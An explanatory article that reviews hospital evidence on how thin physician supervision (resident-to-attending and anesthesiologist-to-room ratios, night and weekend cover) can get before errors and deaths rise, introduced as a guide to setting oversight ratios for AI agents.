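# How thin can supervision get before errors rise? Evidence from hospitals and its bearing on human oversight of AI agents

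## How doctors in training are supervised, and what an oversight ratio measures

Doctors in teaching hospitals treat patients before finishing their training. A fully qualified doctor is responsible for the results, usually for several trainees at once, and cannot be in every room. Each hospital therefore has to decide how many trainees to assign to each supervisor. Assigning four instead of two halves the supervisor time needed, but is worthwhile only if errors do not rise much. Anyone who oversees several workers acting largely on their own faces the same choice.

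Some of those workers are now AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little step-by-step instruction from a person. Someone who asks an agent to fix a fault in a program may get back, an hour later, a set of changed files and a note on what the agent did. In that hour the same person could have started five more agents, or fifty, and nobody can follow the work of fifty as it happens. The overseer has to decide how many to run at once, when to check on them, and what share of their work to examine (the review coverage). Hospitals have made similar decisions for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results, so hospitals are a sensible place to look before anyone sets a ratio for agents.

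### Who supervises whom

The attending physician (in Britain, the consultant) is the fully qualified doctor who supervises trainees and is responsible for the patient's care. A resident is a doctor who is still in specialist training and treats patients under supervision. A nurse anesthetist is a nurse who has completed advanced training in giving anesthetics, and is not a trainee. In American operating rooms, a resident or nurse anesthetist may stay with the patient throughout the operation while an anesthesiologist, the attending for anesthesia, moves between rooms.

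The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programs in the United States. Under ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), in the edition that took effect on July 1, every program must use three levels of supervision:

- **Direct supervision:** the supervisor is physically with the resident for the key parts of the encounter, or follows it live over a telecommunication link.
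- **Indirect supervision:** the supervisor is not watching, but is immediately available for guidance and can come.
- **Oversight:** the supervisor reviews the work and gives feedback afterwards.

The middle level, indirect supervision, includes an attending in an office down the corridor and, as the definition is worded, an attending at home. The attending at home is giving on-call supervision, which means the supervisor is elsewhere but can be reached by phone and can come in. If a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, it matters a great deal whether the attending is two minutes away or thirty, but both count as indirect.

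Responsibility passes to the resident in stages. First-year residents must start under direct supervision. After that, the program director and faculty decide how much authority each resident gets, based on set criteria. Senior residents supervise junior ones, so the number of residents per attending leaves out part of the supervision a beginner receives. The anesthesiology department at the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC) expects its first-year residents to need more direct supervision and its fourth-years to work largely under the two looser levels. The attending stays responsible for the patient at every stage. ACGME also requires each program to set guidelines on when a resident must contact the attending, so escalation, a worker's decision to stop and ask the supervisor for help, depends partly on rules and partly on judgment. The proposed revision of the *Common Program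 Requirements (Residency)* (2026), which ACGME posted for comment in September and wants to bring in from July 2028, keeps the same three levels of supervision.

Programs must match the level of supervision to the patient as well as to the resident, so sicker and more complicated patients get more of it. This is good medicine, but it makes the effect of supervision harder to study. Patients whose care is closely supervised may do worse because they were in more danger to begin with, so a naive comparison could make supervision look harmful. This distortion is called confounding by indication.

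Between 2012 and 2015, ACGME sent visitors to teaching sites belonging to 297 institutions. *Supervision Issue Brief No. 6* (Wagner, Koh and colleagues, 2017) reports what they heard. Nearly all residents said they knew what they could do without direct supervision, but at 90 percent of the institutions nurses relied mainly on trust to judge whether a particular resident could do a procedure alone. One nurse supervisor described walking in on lone residents struggling to draw fluid from a patient's spine. Staff said supervision was weak on nights, weekends and holidays, and when the attending was busy with another emergency and nobody was free to step in. Many faculty members complained instead that billing rules and worries about liability kept them at the resident's side so much that residents finished training unready to work alone. These interviews are more than ten years old and include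 no error rates, but they suggest that the supervision a resident gets on a given night can differ a good deal from the level in the program's policy.

### Ratio, caseload and presence

The supervision ratio, written 1:N, is the number of workers or operations (N) that one supervisor covers at once. Epstein and Dexter, in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (2012), call 1:3 a lower ratio than 1:2, which is arithmetically correct but will strike many readers as backwards. "Thinner" is less likely to be misread, because it always means a larger N.

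People tend to confuse the ratio with caseload, which is how many patients each worker carries, and with presence, which is whether the supervisor is there or only reachable. A hypothetical ward shows that each of the three can change while the other two stay the same.

| Situation | Attendings | Residents | Patients | Supervision ratio | Caseload | Where the attendings are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
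| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 48 | 1:4 | 6 | On the ward |
| One attending leaves | 1 | 8 | 48 | 1:8 | 6 | On the ward |
| Sixteen more patients arrive | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1:4 | 8 | On the ward |
| Both attendings go home for the night | 2 | 8 | 48 | 1:4 | 6 | At home, on call |
| Two residents fall ill | 2 | 6 | 48 | 1:3 | 8 | On the ward |

In the last row, two residents are off sick, so each remaining resident carries a third more patients. The ratio of supervisors to residents goes from 1:4 to 1:3, which an administrator who tracked only that figure would record as an improvement. If errors rose that week, the ratio would not show the cause, because it doesn't measure how many patients each resident has.

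The ratio limits how much direct supervision each resident can get. An attending who divides the day evenly among four residents in different rooms can be with each one for at most a quarter of the time, or an eighth with eight residents. Once the attending has gone home, residents have no direct in-person supervision at any ratio, and the number of residents per attending matters mainly when two need help at the same moment.

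In real hospitals, several things usually change at once. A hospital that shortens its residents' shifts without hiring anyone has fewer residents working at a given hour, so each one's caseload rises. Shorter shifts also add handovers, in which one worker transfers responsibility for a patient to another. A study of such a change measures the combined effect of shorter shifts, higher caseloads and more handovers, unless its design separates them.

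### The ratios written into rules

The supervision rules that apply to every specialty set no number of residents per attending. Anesthesia does have numbers, which suit the field because the unit is easy to count (one room, one patient) and much of the danger falls at predictable times. A critical moment is a stretch of work that requires the supervisor's presence. Epstein and Dexter included the start of a general anesthetic (from the patient's entry into the operating room until three minutes after the breathing tube is in), the minutes after the tube comes out, and turning a patient face down. They also included alarms, such as a blood oxygen saturation below 90 percent for two minutes. A supervision lapse occurs when a critical moment arises and no supervisor is free to attend it.

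The ACGME (2026) requirements for anesthesiology programs bar faculty members from directing anesthesia at more than two locations at once when they supervise residents. Programs must also have enough faculty that supervision does not "vary substantially with the time of day or the day of the week", and faculty may not supervise the conduct of anesthesia over a video link.

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for an anesthesiologist's "medical direction" of up to four anesthetics at once. The conditions stand in eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (1995), a part of the online federal code, and they read as follows in the text of July 2026. For each patient the anesthesiologist must:

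1. examine the patient beforehand;
2. prescribe the anesthesia plan;
3. take part personally in the most demanding parts, including the start of the anesthetic and the waking where these apply;
4. make sure that a qualified person does whatever the anesthesiologist does not;
5. check on the anesthetic at frequent intervals;
6. remain physically present and available for emergencies;
7. provide the care that the patient needs afterwards.

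The anesthesiologist may not take on other work that would break any of these conditions. Overseeing more than four cases at once no longer counts as medical direction. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that handles Medicare claims, uses the term "medical supervision" instead.

The written limits are 1:2 for residents and, in effect, 1:4 for nurse anesthetists. A department can operate under both at once. BIDMC, a teaching hospital in Boston, says its anesthesiologists direct residents, nurse anesthetists or both in the care of two to four patients, so an average ratio from a department like that would combine cases under two different limits. Medicare's rule for teaching cases makes the ratio even harder to interpret. It requires a teaching anesthesiologist to be present for every key part of the procedure and one to be immediately available throughout,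 but it lets different members of the same group share the job. When they do, the ratio describes the group more than any one doctor.

Medicare also allows a 1:4 ratio in certain outpatient clinics, where a teaching physician may direct up to four residents who see patients alone. The visits must be of low or moderate complexity, and each resident must have completed more than six months of training. The physician must be close by, have no other duties at the time, and review every visit with the resident during it or immediately afterwards. Anyone applying a 1:4 ratio elsewhere has to apply its conditions too, which differ between the clinic and the operating room. The clinic physician reviews all the work but need not be in the room, while the physician supervising in the operating room must be present at the most demanding moments and check periodically in between.

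These numbers by themselves are little evidence of safety. One is a condition of accreditation and the other a condition of payment, and neither comes with an error rate to justify it. According to Epstein and Dexter, many hospitals keep patients' insurance details from the staff, so they follow Medicare's payment rule when supervising the care of every patient.

### How researchers count errors

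Measuring the effect of an oversight ratio requires counting errors, and the count depends heavily on the definitions. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) defines a serious medical error as one that harms a patient or has substantial potential to do so. If a resident orders ten times the right dose of a drug and the patient is harmed by it, the injury is a preventable adverse event. If a nurse stops the order, or the patient gets the drug and by luck shows no ill effect, the error is a near miss. Both count as serious medical errors. The total excludes errors with little or no potential for harm, as well as injuries that no error caused, such as a reaction to a correctly chosen and correctly given drug.

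Their trial, which compared work schedules in six pediatric intensive care units, combined several ways of finding errors. Physician observers followed the residents around the clock, for 72,102 hours in all. Nurses reviewed the patients' charts, generally five days a week, and collected reports from staff. Two physicians who did not know which hospital or schedule an incident came from then rated it independently. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement scored between 0.52 and 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team calls that good, but it also means that trained doctors using a written definition quite often disagreed at first about how to rate an incident.

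If a study relies on staff reports, adding an attending to the night shift also adds someone who notices and reports mistakes, so the recorded error rate can rise while the true rate falls. Outside observers who follow residents under both arrangements remove much of this distortion, but they are expensive. They also cannot be blinded to which arrangement they are watching, and residents may behave differently when a doctor is beside them taking notes.

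### What a count of deaths can miss

Deaths are far easier to count than errors. Hospitals already record them, nobody disputes the classification, and they are the most important outcome. But most serious errors do not kill, and most hospital deaths have other causes, so a real change in errors can be undetectable in the death count.

A hypothetical intensive care unit tries two levels of supervision for 10,000 patient-days each, or 2,000 five-day admissions. Under closer supervision, residents make 80 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, about the same as the 79 that Landrigan and colleagues measured under one of their schedules. Under thinner supervision, they make 25 percent more, or 100 per 1,000. The example assumes that 3 percent of patients die under closer supervision and that one serious error in 200 causes a death that would not otherwise have happened. By chance alone, the difference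 between two counts varies by roughly the square root of their sum.

| | Thicker | Thinner | Difference | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | √1,800 ≈ 42 |
| Deaths | 60 | 61 | 1 | √121 = 11 |

The difference in errors is nearly five times the typical chance variation. Real errors cluster, since one exhausted resident or one very complicated patient can account for many, but the difference would still stand out even if clustering doubled the chance variation. A study of this size could not reliably detect the extra death. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, a study would need about 950 times as many patients, or about 1.9 million admissions under each arrangement.

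The result holds even if the guess of one in 200 is replaced with one in 20. Errors would then account for 40 of the 60 deaths, which is hard to believe, and thinner supervision would produce 70 deaths. That difference of 10 could still be due to chance.

A finding of "no difference in deaths" therefore does not rule out more deaths or more serious errors. In the example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 fewer deaths to about 23 more. Suppose the investigators had run a noninferiority trial, which tests whether one arrangement is worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance, with a margin of 25 extra deaths in 2,000 admissions. The thinner arrangement would pass despite 200 additional serious errors. Similarly, Landrigan and colleagues believe that an earlier trial of shift limits, which found no change in mortality, had too little statistical power.

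Error counts have the opposite weakness because they combine near misses with preventable injuries. A rise in serious errors could therefore consist mostly of mistakes that a nurse or pharmacist caught in time. A study is much more useful if it reports near misses and injuries separately.

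## The view that a supervisor on call is enough

Two teams of doctors ran randomized trials of closer supervision, one on a general ward and one in intensive care, and both came to doubt that it helps patients much. Meeta Kerlin, who led the intensive-care trial, said in a 2013 Penn Medicine news release that the residents and nurses there were "completely competent to handle these patients". She argued that patients would do as well when those staff could reach an attending on call as when the attending was at the bedside. Kathleen Finn, who led the ward trial, advised residency programs in Physician's Weekly's *Effects of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision* not to assume "that more supervision is always better".

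Supporters of this view reason that an attending would have done the same thing as the resident in most of a day's work, so watching changes nothing. The attending matters in the few decisions the resident would get wrong, and if the resident recognizes those and phones, having the attending in the room adds little beyond speed. Whether residents do recognize them and phone is a separate question. Supporters also argue that constant watching deprives residents of the practice they need to learn to make decisions. A doctor who never made decisions alone in training will have to start on later patients, with no supervision.

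### Joining the morning rounds

Finn, Metlay and Chang (2018), in *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors*, tested this view on a general medical service at Massachusetts General Hospital. Twenty-two attendings each worked under two levels of supervision, in random order, so that each attending could be compared with themselves. Under closer supervision, the attending joined work rounds, when the team sees the patients already on the ward each morning and decides the day's plan. Under standard supervision, the residents did those rounds alone and discussed the patients with the attending later. Attendings saw new admissions with the residents under both levels.

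The trial ran for nine months and covered 1,259 hospitalizations, or 5,772 patient-days. The team expected closer supervision to make patients safer, according to the trial's registration (reproduced in Syfrah, 2017). Nurses searched charts, incident reports and pharmacy records for possible errors, and four physicians classified what the nurses found without knowing which supervision arrangement was in force.

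| Per 1,000 patient-days | Standard supervision | Closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors (95 percent interval) | 107.6 (85.8 to 133.7) | 91.1 (76.9 to 104.0) |
| Preventable adverse events | 80.0 | 70.9 |
| Near misses (the remainder) | 27.6 | 20.2 |

Every row favors closer supervision, but the difference in errors could be due to chance (P = 0.21). In *See One, Do One, Call Me Later*, a review for medical educators, Frank notes that the team sized the trial to detect a 40 percent difference, a figure taken from a study of pediatric handovers. The observed difference was 15 percent. Few people would expect an attending's presence on morning rounds to prevent 40 percent of all errors, so the trial was likely to miss any realistic benefit.

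If the arms are treated as independent, the two published intervals put the effect of closer supervision roughly between 35 percent fewer errors and 11 percent more. The same calculation gives a P value of 0.22, close to the published one. The observed 15 percent reduction, if real, would mean about 95 fewer errors over as many patient-days as the trial covered. Frank notes that nearly all the errors did little harm, which makes this less alarming. But the trial cannot rule out a reduction of a third, which would be a large benefit.

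The difference would probably be larger elsewhere, because the trial's attendings were highly rated teachers and the trial avoided the summer months, when new interns (first-year residents) arrive.

The effects on the residents were clearer. Rounds lasted 202 minutes on average either way, but interns spoke for 55 minutes when an attending was present and 64 minutes when one was not. With an attending present, 72 percent of interns felt autonomous, compared with 91 percent without one. Among more senior residents, 58 percent felt autonomous with an attending and 97 percent without. Interns also felt less efficient when an attending was present. But all of the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 80 percent when they did not.

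It is hard to say whether nine fewer minutes of talk is a loss. An intern may talk less because the attending has taken over, or because the attending has quickly settled a question the team would have debated. Nobody tested whether the residents learned less or became worse doctors. Ciarkowski, summarizing the trial for hospital physicians, also notes that this program particularly emphasizes autonomy, so its residents may have missed it more than others would.

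Other residents have welcomed more supervision. At Harbor-UCLA, a public hospital in Los Angeles County, *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* compared teams of five trainees per attending with teams of two or three. Residents on the smaller teams gave higher ratings to their education and the time spent on teaching. Patients' outcomes did not differ, but the smaller teams had only 184 patients, so this result provides almost no information about the effect of team size on outcomes. The extra attending at Harbor-UCLA gave each trainee more of a teacher's time, whereas the attending in Boston joined a meeting that the residents had been running themselves. The loss of autonomy may therefore depend more on how an attending joins in than on how many trainees each attending has.

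### Intensive care at night

Kerlin, Small and colleagues randomly assigned each week of a year to one of two night arrangements in a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital (*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, 2013). In some weeks, an intensivist (an attending who specializes in intensive care) worked in the unit with three residents from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the three residents had no attending in the unit but could phone the two daytime intensivists and their fellows (doctors in the further training that follows residency).

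The supervision ratio was better on nights without an intensivist in the unit, when three residents had two attendings instead of one. But the residents had no supervisor physically present on those nights, which makes this trial an unusually direct test of the view.

Of the 820 patients whose first night was covered by an in-house intensivist, 154 (19 percent) died in the unit, compared with 139 of the 778 (18 percent) whose first night was not. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the relative risk of death with an intensivist present was 1.07 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.28). Having an intensivist present did not shorten patients' stays in intensive care either. Kerlin and colleagues also found no benefit in the groups where they most expected one: the sickest patients, those who arrived at night, and those treated between July and September by the newest residents.

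The interval is wide in practical terms. It runs from about 18 deaths prevented per 1,000 admissions with an intensivist in the unit to about 50 extra deaths. Hospitals have spent a good deal on improvements smaller than 18 fewer deaths per 1,000. The team also didn't count errors, which can rise without a visible change in deaths.

On nights when an intensivist was present, that intensivist also took over responsibility for every patient at 7 p.m. and gave it back in the morning. On other nights, the daytime intensivists kept it. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that these handovers may have harmed some patients, cancelling out a benefit to others. Dalabih and Habib (2013), in *Nighttime Intensivists*, offer a different explanation: residents at night mostly carry out plans that the day team has already made. If so, much of the night's supervision had taken place before the attending went home.

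Most residents who answered a survey said that the night intensivist improved care and their education while still leaving them appropriate autonomy. Only 41 of 91 replied, and the questions were positively worded, but the answers hardly support the claim that a supervisor's presence stifles trainees.

Studies from other hospitals mostly match the trial's result on deaths. *An official American Thoracic Society systematic review* (2017) gathered 18 studies of intensivists at night, 17 of them observational. The pooled odds ratio for death was 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.29, where 1 means no difference and a lower number means lower odds of death with a night intensivist. This estimate comes from only four of the studies, including the Pennsylvania trial. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* likewise reports no link between night cover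 and deaths in a country where the usual arrangement is a senior trainee in the unit and an intensivist on call.

The evidence makes it unlikely that night intensivists transform survival in units like these, but the pooled interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.75, which would be a major improvement. *Nighttime physician staffing improves patient outcomes* (2016), an essay that argues against the proposition in its title, therefore goes too far in saying there is enough evidence to "forcefully conclude" that night intensivists do not improve survival.

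### English hospitals at weekends

Emergency patients admitted to hospital at a weekend die more often than those admitted on a weekday. In 2013, the English health service began a policy of seven-day services, partly in the belief that absent consultants were to blame. The HiSLAC (High-intensity Specialist-Led Acute Care) project tested that belief.

*Increasing specialist intensity at weekends to improve outcomes for patients* (Bion, Aldridge and Beet, 2021) describes an annual survey that asked hospital specialists how long they had spent on emergency patients on one Sunday and one Wednesday in June. In the first year, 115 hospital trusts took part, and the typical trust gave emergency patients 48 percent as much specialist time per admission on the Sunday as on the Wednesday. The risk of death was 9 percent higher for weekend admissions.

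The trusts that cut consultant numbers most on Sundays did not have the largest weekend excess in deaths, which is evidence that missing consultants did not cause the extra deaths. The correlation between the size of the cut and the excess was −0.015, and 0.077 over five years, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Fewer than half of the specialists replied, and one Sunday a year represented every weekend. The resulting random error pulls a correlation toward zero even when a real relationship exists. There was also no trust with full Sunday cover for comparison. No trust matched its own Wednesday level on Sunday, and nine in ten provided less than 70 percent of it.

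The project's review of case records bears more directly on errors. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) reports what 79 senior doctors found when they examined the records of 4,000 emergency admissions at 20 trusts. They found 803 errors among 2,000 weekend admissions and 815 among 2,000 weekday ones. The adjusted rate ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.07, which appears to rule out a weekend increase of more than 7 percent. For harm that followed from an error, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a wider interval from 0.57 to 1.38.

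This appears to be the most precise evidence for the view, but two reviewers reading the same record barely agreed on how many errors it contained. Their reliability score was 0.026, where 1 is perfect agreement. If many of the recorded errors reflect the reviewer more than the patient's care, they will be spread equally across weekends and weekdays and hide a real difference. The method still had some value, since the same reviewers recorded 22 percent fewer errors in 2016–17 than in 2012–13, although they could see the dates, which may have influenced their counts.

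Of the nine types of error compared, only errors in resuscitation stood out. They were 2.6 times as common among weekend admissions (interval 1.15 to 5.91). But there were only a few dozen of them, and one type in nine could easily differ by chance. Still, a senior doctor's late arrival would do the most harm in resuscitation, so it is the type of error to look at first in a larger study.

The records also suggest another cause for the weekend deaths. Weekend patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance (52 percent against 42) and more likely to need palliative care. NIHR's *Hospital emergency care is as good at the weekend as on weekdays*, a summary from the project's funder, says the belief that care is worse at weekends has been disproved, but the reviewers agreed too little with one another to establish that. The project's own report gives a more cautious explanation, which seems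 about right. Specialists may give urgent care on all seven days and spend the extra weekday hours on work that can wait. If so, halving total specialist time would not necessarily halve the time spent on the patients in most danger.

### Operating without the attending at the table

In surgery, an attending who has not scrubbed (washed, gowned and gloved) can watch and advise but, unlike one who has, cannot take over the operation at once. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) records whether the attending scrubbed, and researchers have used those records to study whether residents operate safely without a scrubbed attending.

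Physician's Weekly reported the largest such study, in which Joseph Oliver and colleagues identified 138,750 operations that residents performed alone between 2004 and 2019. The odds ratio for death was 1.03 compared with operations that surgeons performed alone. The team also paired nearly all of the residents' operations with similar ones in which a resident operated beside a scrubbed attending, and again found no significant difference in deaths or complications. Tonelli and colleagues made the same comparison for 11,181 common general operations, such as hernia repairs and removals of the appendix or gallbladder, and got the same result.

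Attendings choose when to scrub in, though, and a sensible one stays out when the case is easy and the resident is good. Matching is supposed to correct for this by comparing similar operations, but it does so only for the easy cases and provides no evidence about the hard ones. A hypothetical hospital with 10,000 operations shows why.

| Operations | Number | Does the attending scrub? | Deaths per 1,000 with scrubbing | Deaths per 1,000 without |
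|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,000 | No | 5 | 5 |
| Simple | 1,000 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Difficult | 8,000 | Yes | 15 | 30 |

Researchers who match the operations in which the attending did not scrub with similar ones in which the attending did will compare the first two rows, find five deaths in each, and correctly conclude that scrubbing would have made no difference to those 1,000 patients. Their comparison leaves out the difficult operations. If the hospital then told its attendings to stop scrubbing altogether, 120 more patients would die.

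Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues make this criticism of both matched studies in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*. The VA records support it. Operations without a scrubbed attending averaged 13.6 on a standard scale of surgical complexity, compared with 19.0 for the rest, and the residents who performed them were slightly more likely to be in their fifth year or beyond. In the general operations that Tonelli's team studied, the attending did not scrub in for 13 percent of hernia repairs but only 4 percent of partial colon removals.

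A second problem is that an attending can scrub in partway through, after the resident has run into trouble. The operation and any complications that follow then count toward the group where the attending scrubbed in, which makes residents operating alone look safer than they are.

Kashner and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened if the attendings who scrubbed had not. In the raw figures, 1.5 percent of patients with a scrubbed attending died within 30 days, compared with 1.2 percent of those whose attending did not scrub. But after the team adjusted for the patient, the operation, the resident's seniority and the hospital, a scrubbed attending was associated with 14 percent fewer deaths (interval 0.3 to 29.9), 8 percent fewer complications and 18 percent fewer readmissions.

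That estimate should also be read with caution. Its lower limit for deaths is barely above zero, and its sign depends entirely on the adjustment, which has to capture everything attendings notice when they decide whether to scrub in. But it addresses what a hospital needs to know before it reduces supervision, unlike the matched studies, which mainly show that attendings are good at picking the cases in which they can stand back.

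Operating without a scrubbed attending was also only a small reduction in supervision. In 91 percent of these operations, the attending was still in the operating room, and in the rest the attending was nearby and available, not on call at home.

### Units that start with less supervision

The same is true, to varying degrees, of the other studies. The Boston residents saw every new patient with an attending and discussed the others daily. The Pennsylvania residents worked in a unit that intensivists ran all day, with roughly one nurse for every two patients. Both trials compared the hospital's normal practice with closer supervision, so they tested the effect of adding supervision where residents already had a good deal of it.

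Adding supervision where there is already plenty can prevent few errors even if removing most of it would let many through. Suppose a nurse, a pharmacist, an attending on the phone and an attending the next morning check a resident's work in turn, and each check catches half of the errors that reach it. Of 160 errors, 10 would get through. A fifth check would stop another 5, a difference that a trial could easily miss. With only one check, 80 would get through.

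The best evidence from settings with thinner supervision is an observational study by Wallace and colleagues (2012), which Kerlin and colleagues compared with their own. It covered 65,752 patients in 49 American intensive care units. In "high-intensity" units, an intensivist ran every patient's care by day or had to be consulted on it, while in "low-intensity" units consulting one was optional. Wallace's team repeated the analysis on a second, less detailed set of records from Pennsylvania. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of death with the night cover named in the first column.

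| Night cover, compared with any other | Low-intensity days | High-intensity days |
|---|---|---|
| Intensivist, 49 units | 0.62 (0.39 to 0.97) | 1.08 (0.63 to 1.84) |
| Intensivist, Pennsylvania records | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.99) | 0.97 (0.67 to 1.39) |
| Intensivist or resident, 49 units | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.59) | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.65) |

Adding a night intensivist made no detectable difference in units where intensivists already supervised by day, as in Kerlin's trial, but was associated with substantially fewer deaths in units where they did not. Diminishing returns from supervision would produce this pattern.

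This finding is not secure. Only six of the low-intensity units had night intensivists, the raw death rates hardly differed, and the gap between the two kinds of unit in the Pennsylvania records could have been due to chance. *An official American Thoracic Society systematic review* also split its studies by daytime staffing and found much the same null result in each group. Although six units is a small sample, the pattern is more likely real than not, because the mechanism is plausible and both datasets lean the same way.

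The last row of the table concerns the residents themselves. Patients in units with an intensivist or a resident on site overnight had less than half the odds of dying of patients in units with neither, some of which had no doctor in the unit at all. The true effect is probably smaller, because hospitals that differ this much in staffing also differ in other ways. Even so, the result fits the view in one respect, since having a trained doctor there at night may matter far more than whether that doctor is an attending.

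A Brazilian trial in 30 intensive care units casts some doubt on the idea that thinly supervised units have the most to gain from remote supervision. Critical Care Reviews describes the setting as promising because public hospitals there often lack specialists and structured rounds. Half the units received remote rounds with an experienced intensivist on top of their usual care. Empendium's *Randomized trial of tele–critical care* reports that these rounds took place only on weekdays, with monthly meetings to review each unit's performance. HealthDay's *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients* (2024) reports no reduction in the length of stay, and deaths did not fall significantly either.

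One possible explanation is that a scheduled video round can't help a patient who collapses at 3 a.m. Another is that much of the trial, which Links Medicus dates from June 2019 to April 2021, fell during the pandemic. But the result still counts against both the idea that any added supervision helps where there is little and the hope that an expert on a screen can make up for one who is missing.

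In the Pennsylvania trial, residents had to review every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour. The intensivists at home took a median of two calls a night, as did the fellows. Dalabih and Habib single out the review requirement as a possible reason why patients did equally well. The trial did not test an arrangement in which attendings go home and residents decide when to call.

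None of these trials had a noninferiority design either, which is needed to show that less supervision is safe. The results from Finn and colleagues are compatible with anything from 10 percent fewer errors under standard supervision than under closer supervision to about 55 percent more. Standard supervision would pass a noninferiority test only if the hospital had agreed beforehand to tolerate an increase in errors of more than half.

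## The view that thinner supervision harms patients

People who think thinner supervision harms patients rely mostly on evidence from hospitals where the number of operations or patients per attending varied in the ordinary course of work. Neither the Boston trial nor the Philadelphia one set out to vary this ratio. They argue that an attending who covers more rooms spends less time in each, so trouble goes unnoticed for longer and help arrives later. Most of these delays do no harm, but even a small added risk injures many people if it applies to hundreds of thousands of patients.

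### Older studies of closer supervision

Farnan and colleagues (2012) searched the literature from 1966 to 2010 and found 24 controlled studies of how clinical supervision affects patients and trainees in psychiatry, emergency medicine, surgery, anesthesia and internal medicine. Closer supervision improved outcomes for patients or for trainees' education, even in activities that already had some supervision. This counts against the argument that the null trials showed no effect because the residents already had enough supervision.

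The review is weak evidence, though, as Farnan and colleagues warned. Its studies were small and not randomized, and they had no objective measure of how much supervision anyone received. Improvements included gains in residents' learning as well as in patient survival. Small studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published, which would bias any review toward favorable results. The review's largely favorable conclusion predates both randomized trials.

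*Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes* (2000), an earlier and much larger study, compared Medicare surgical patients who had an anesthesiologist directing their anesthesia with those who did not. The odds of death within 30 days were 8 percent higher without an anesthesiologist's direction, or about 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Complications were equally common in both groups, but among patients who had a complication, about 7 more per 1,000 died without that direction. If the study adequately adjusted for differences between the patients, the anesthesiologists helped patients survive complications but did not prevent them.

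This was a comparison between some direction and none. It can't show whether an anesthesiologist with four rooms is worse than one with two.

### One anesthesiologist, several operating rooms

The best evidence on the ratio itself comes from *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022). The study began with 866,453 adults who had major inpatient surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. In the operations studied, an anesthesiologist directed the care while another anesthesia clinician, usually a nurse anesthetist, stayed with the patient. The anesthesiologists signed in and out of each operation electronically, so Burns and colleagues could calculate how many operations each one was covering at any minute.

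That number can change several times during one operation, so the team averaged it over time. Suppose the anesthesiologist covers two rooms for 12 minutes of a two-hour operation, three for 60 minutes and four for 48. The average is (12 × 2 + 60 × 3 + 48 × 4) ÷ 120, or 3.3, which puts the patient in the group with more than three and up to four operations per anesthesiologist.

The team then matched patients on a propensity score, which is the estimated chance of being in a particular group given the patient, the operation and the hospital. This left 578,815 patients. The outcome was death within 30 days or a major cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication.

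| Average number of operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication | Odds ratio (95 percent interval) | One extra patient harmed per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Baseline | |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) | about 530 operations |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) | about 145 operations |

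The last column is 1 divided by the gap. For the largest gap, 0.69 percentage points, that is 1 divided by 0.0069, or about 145. A treatable infection and a death count equally as "harmed".

Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that fixing whatever causes the difference could spare hundreds of thousands of patients. That looks too high. If the whole difference is causal, moving a million operations from the thinnest coverage to the baseline would spare about 6,900 patients. That is still a serious number, but sparing even 100,000 would take more than 14 million operations.

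These results are consistent with the null trials. A randomized trial would need about 17,000 patients in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5.06 to 5.75 percent, and more than 200,000 per arm to detect the smaller rise to 5.25 percent. Kerlin and colleagues had about 1,600 patients in their main comparison. A trial of that size could easily find no effect even if thinner supervision caused this much harm.

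The results fit poorly with the older Medicare study. A patient who has a complication and then dies counts only once in the combined outcome that Burns and colleagues used. If thin coverage only made anesthesiologists slower to rescue patients who already had complications, the combined rate would barely change. The rate rose, so if thin coverage was the cause, it must also have led to more complications. Nobody in either study watched the anesthesiologists at work, and the explanation is still open.

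### Could harder cases explain it?

Confounding by indication in these records would mostly make thin coverage look less harmful than it is. Kheterpal said that anesthesiologists have long thought covering four rooms at once should be "reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If they act on that, and the matching missed some of what they noticed about the patients, the thinly covered patients were at lower risk to begin with and the true increase in harm is larger than 14 percent.

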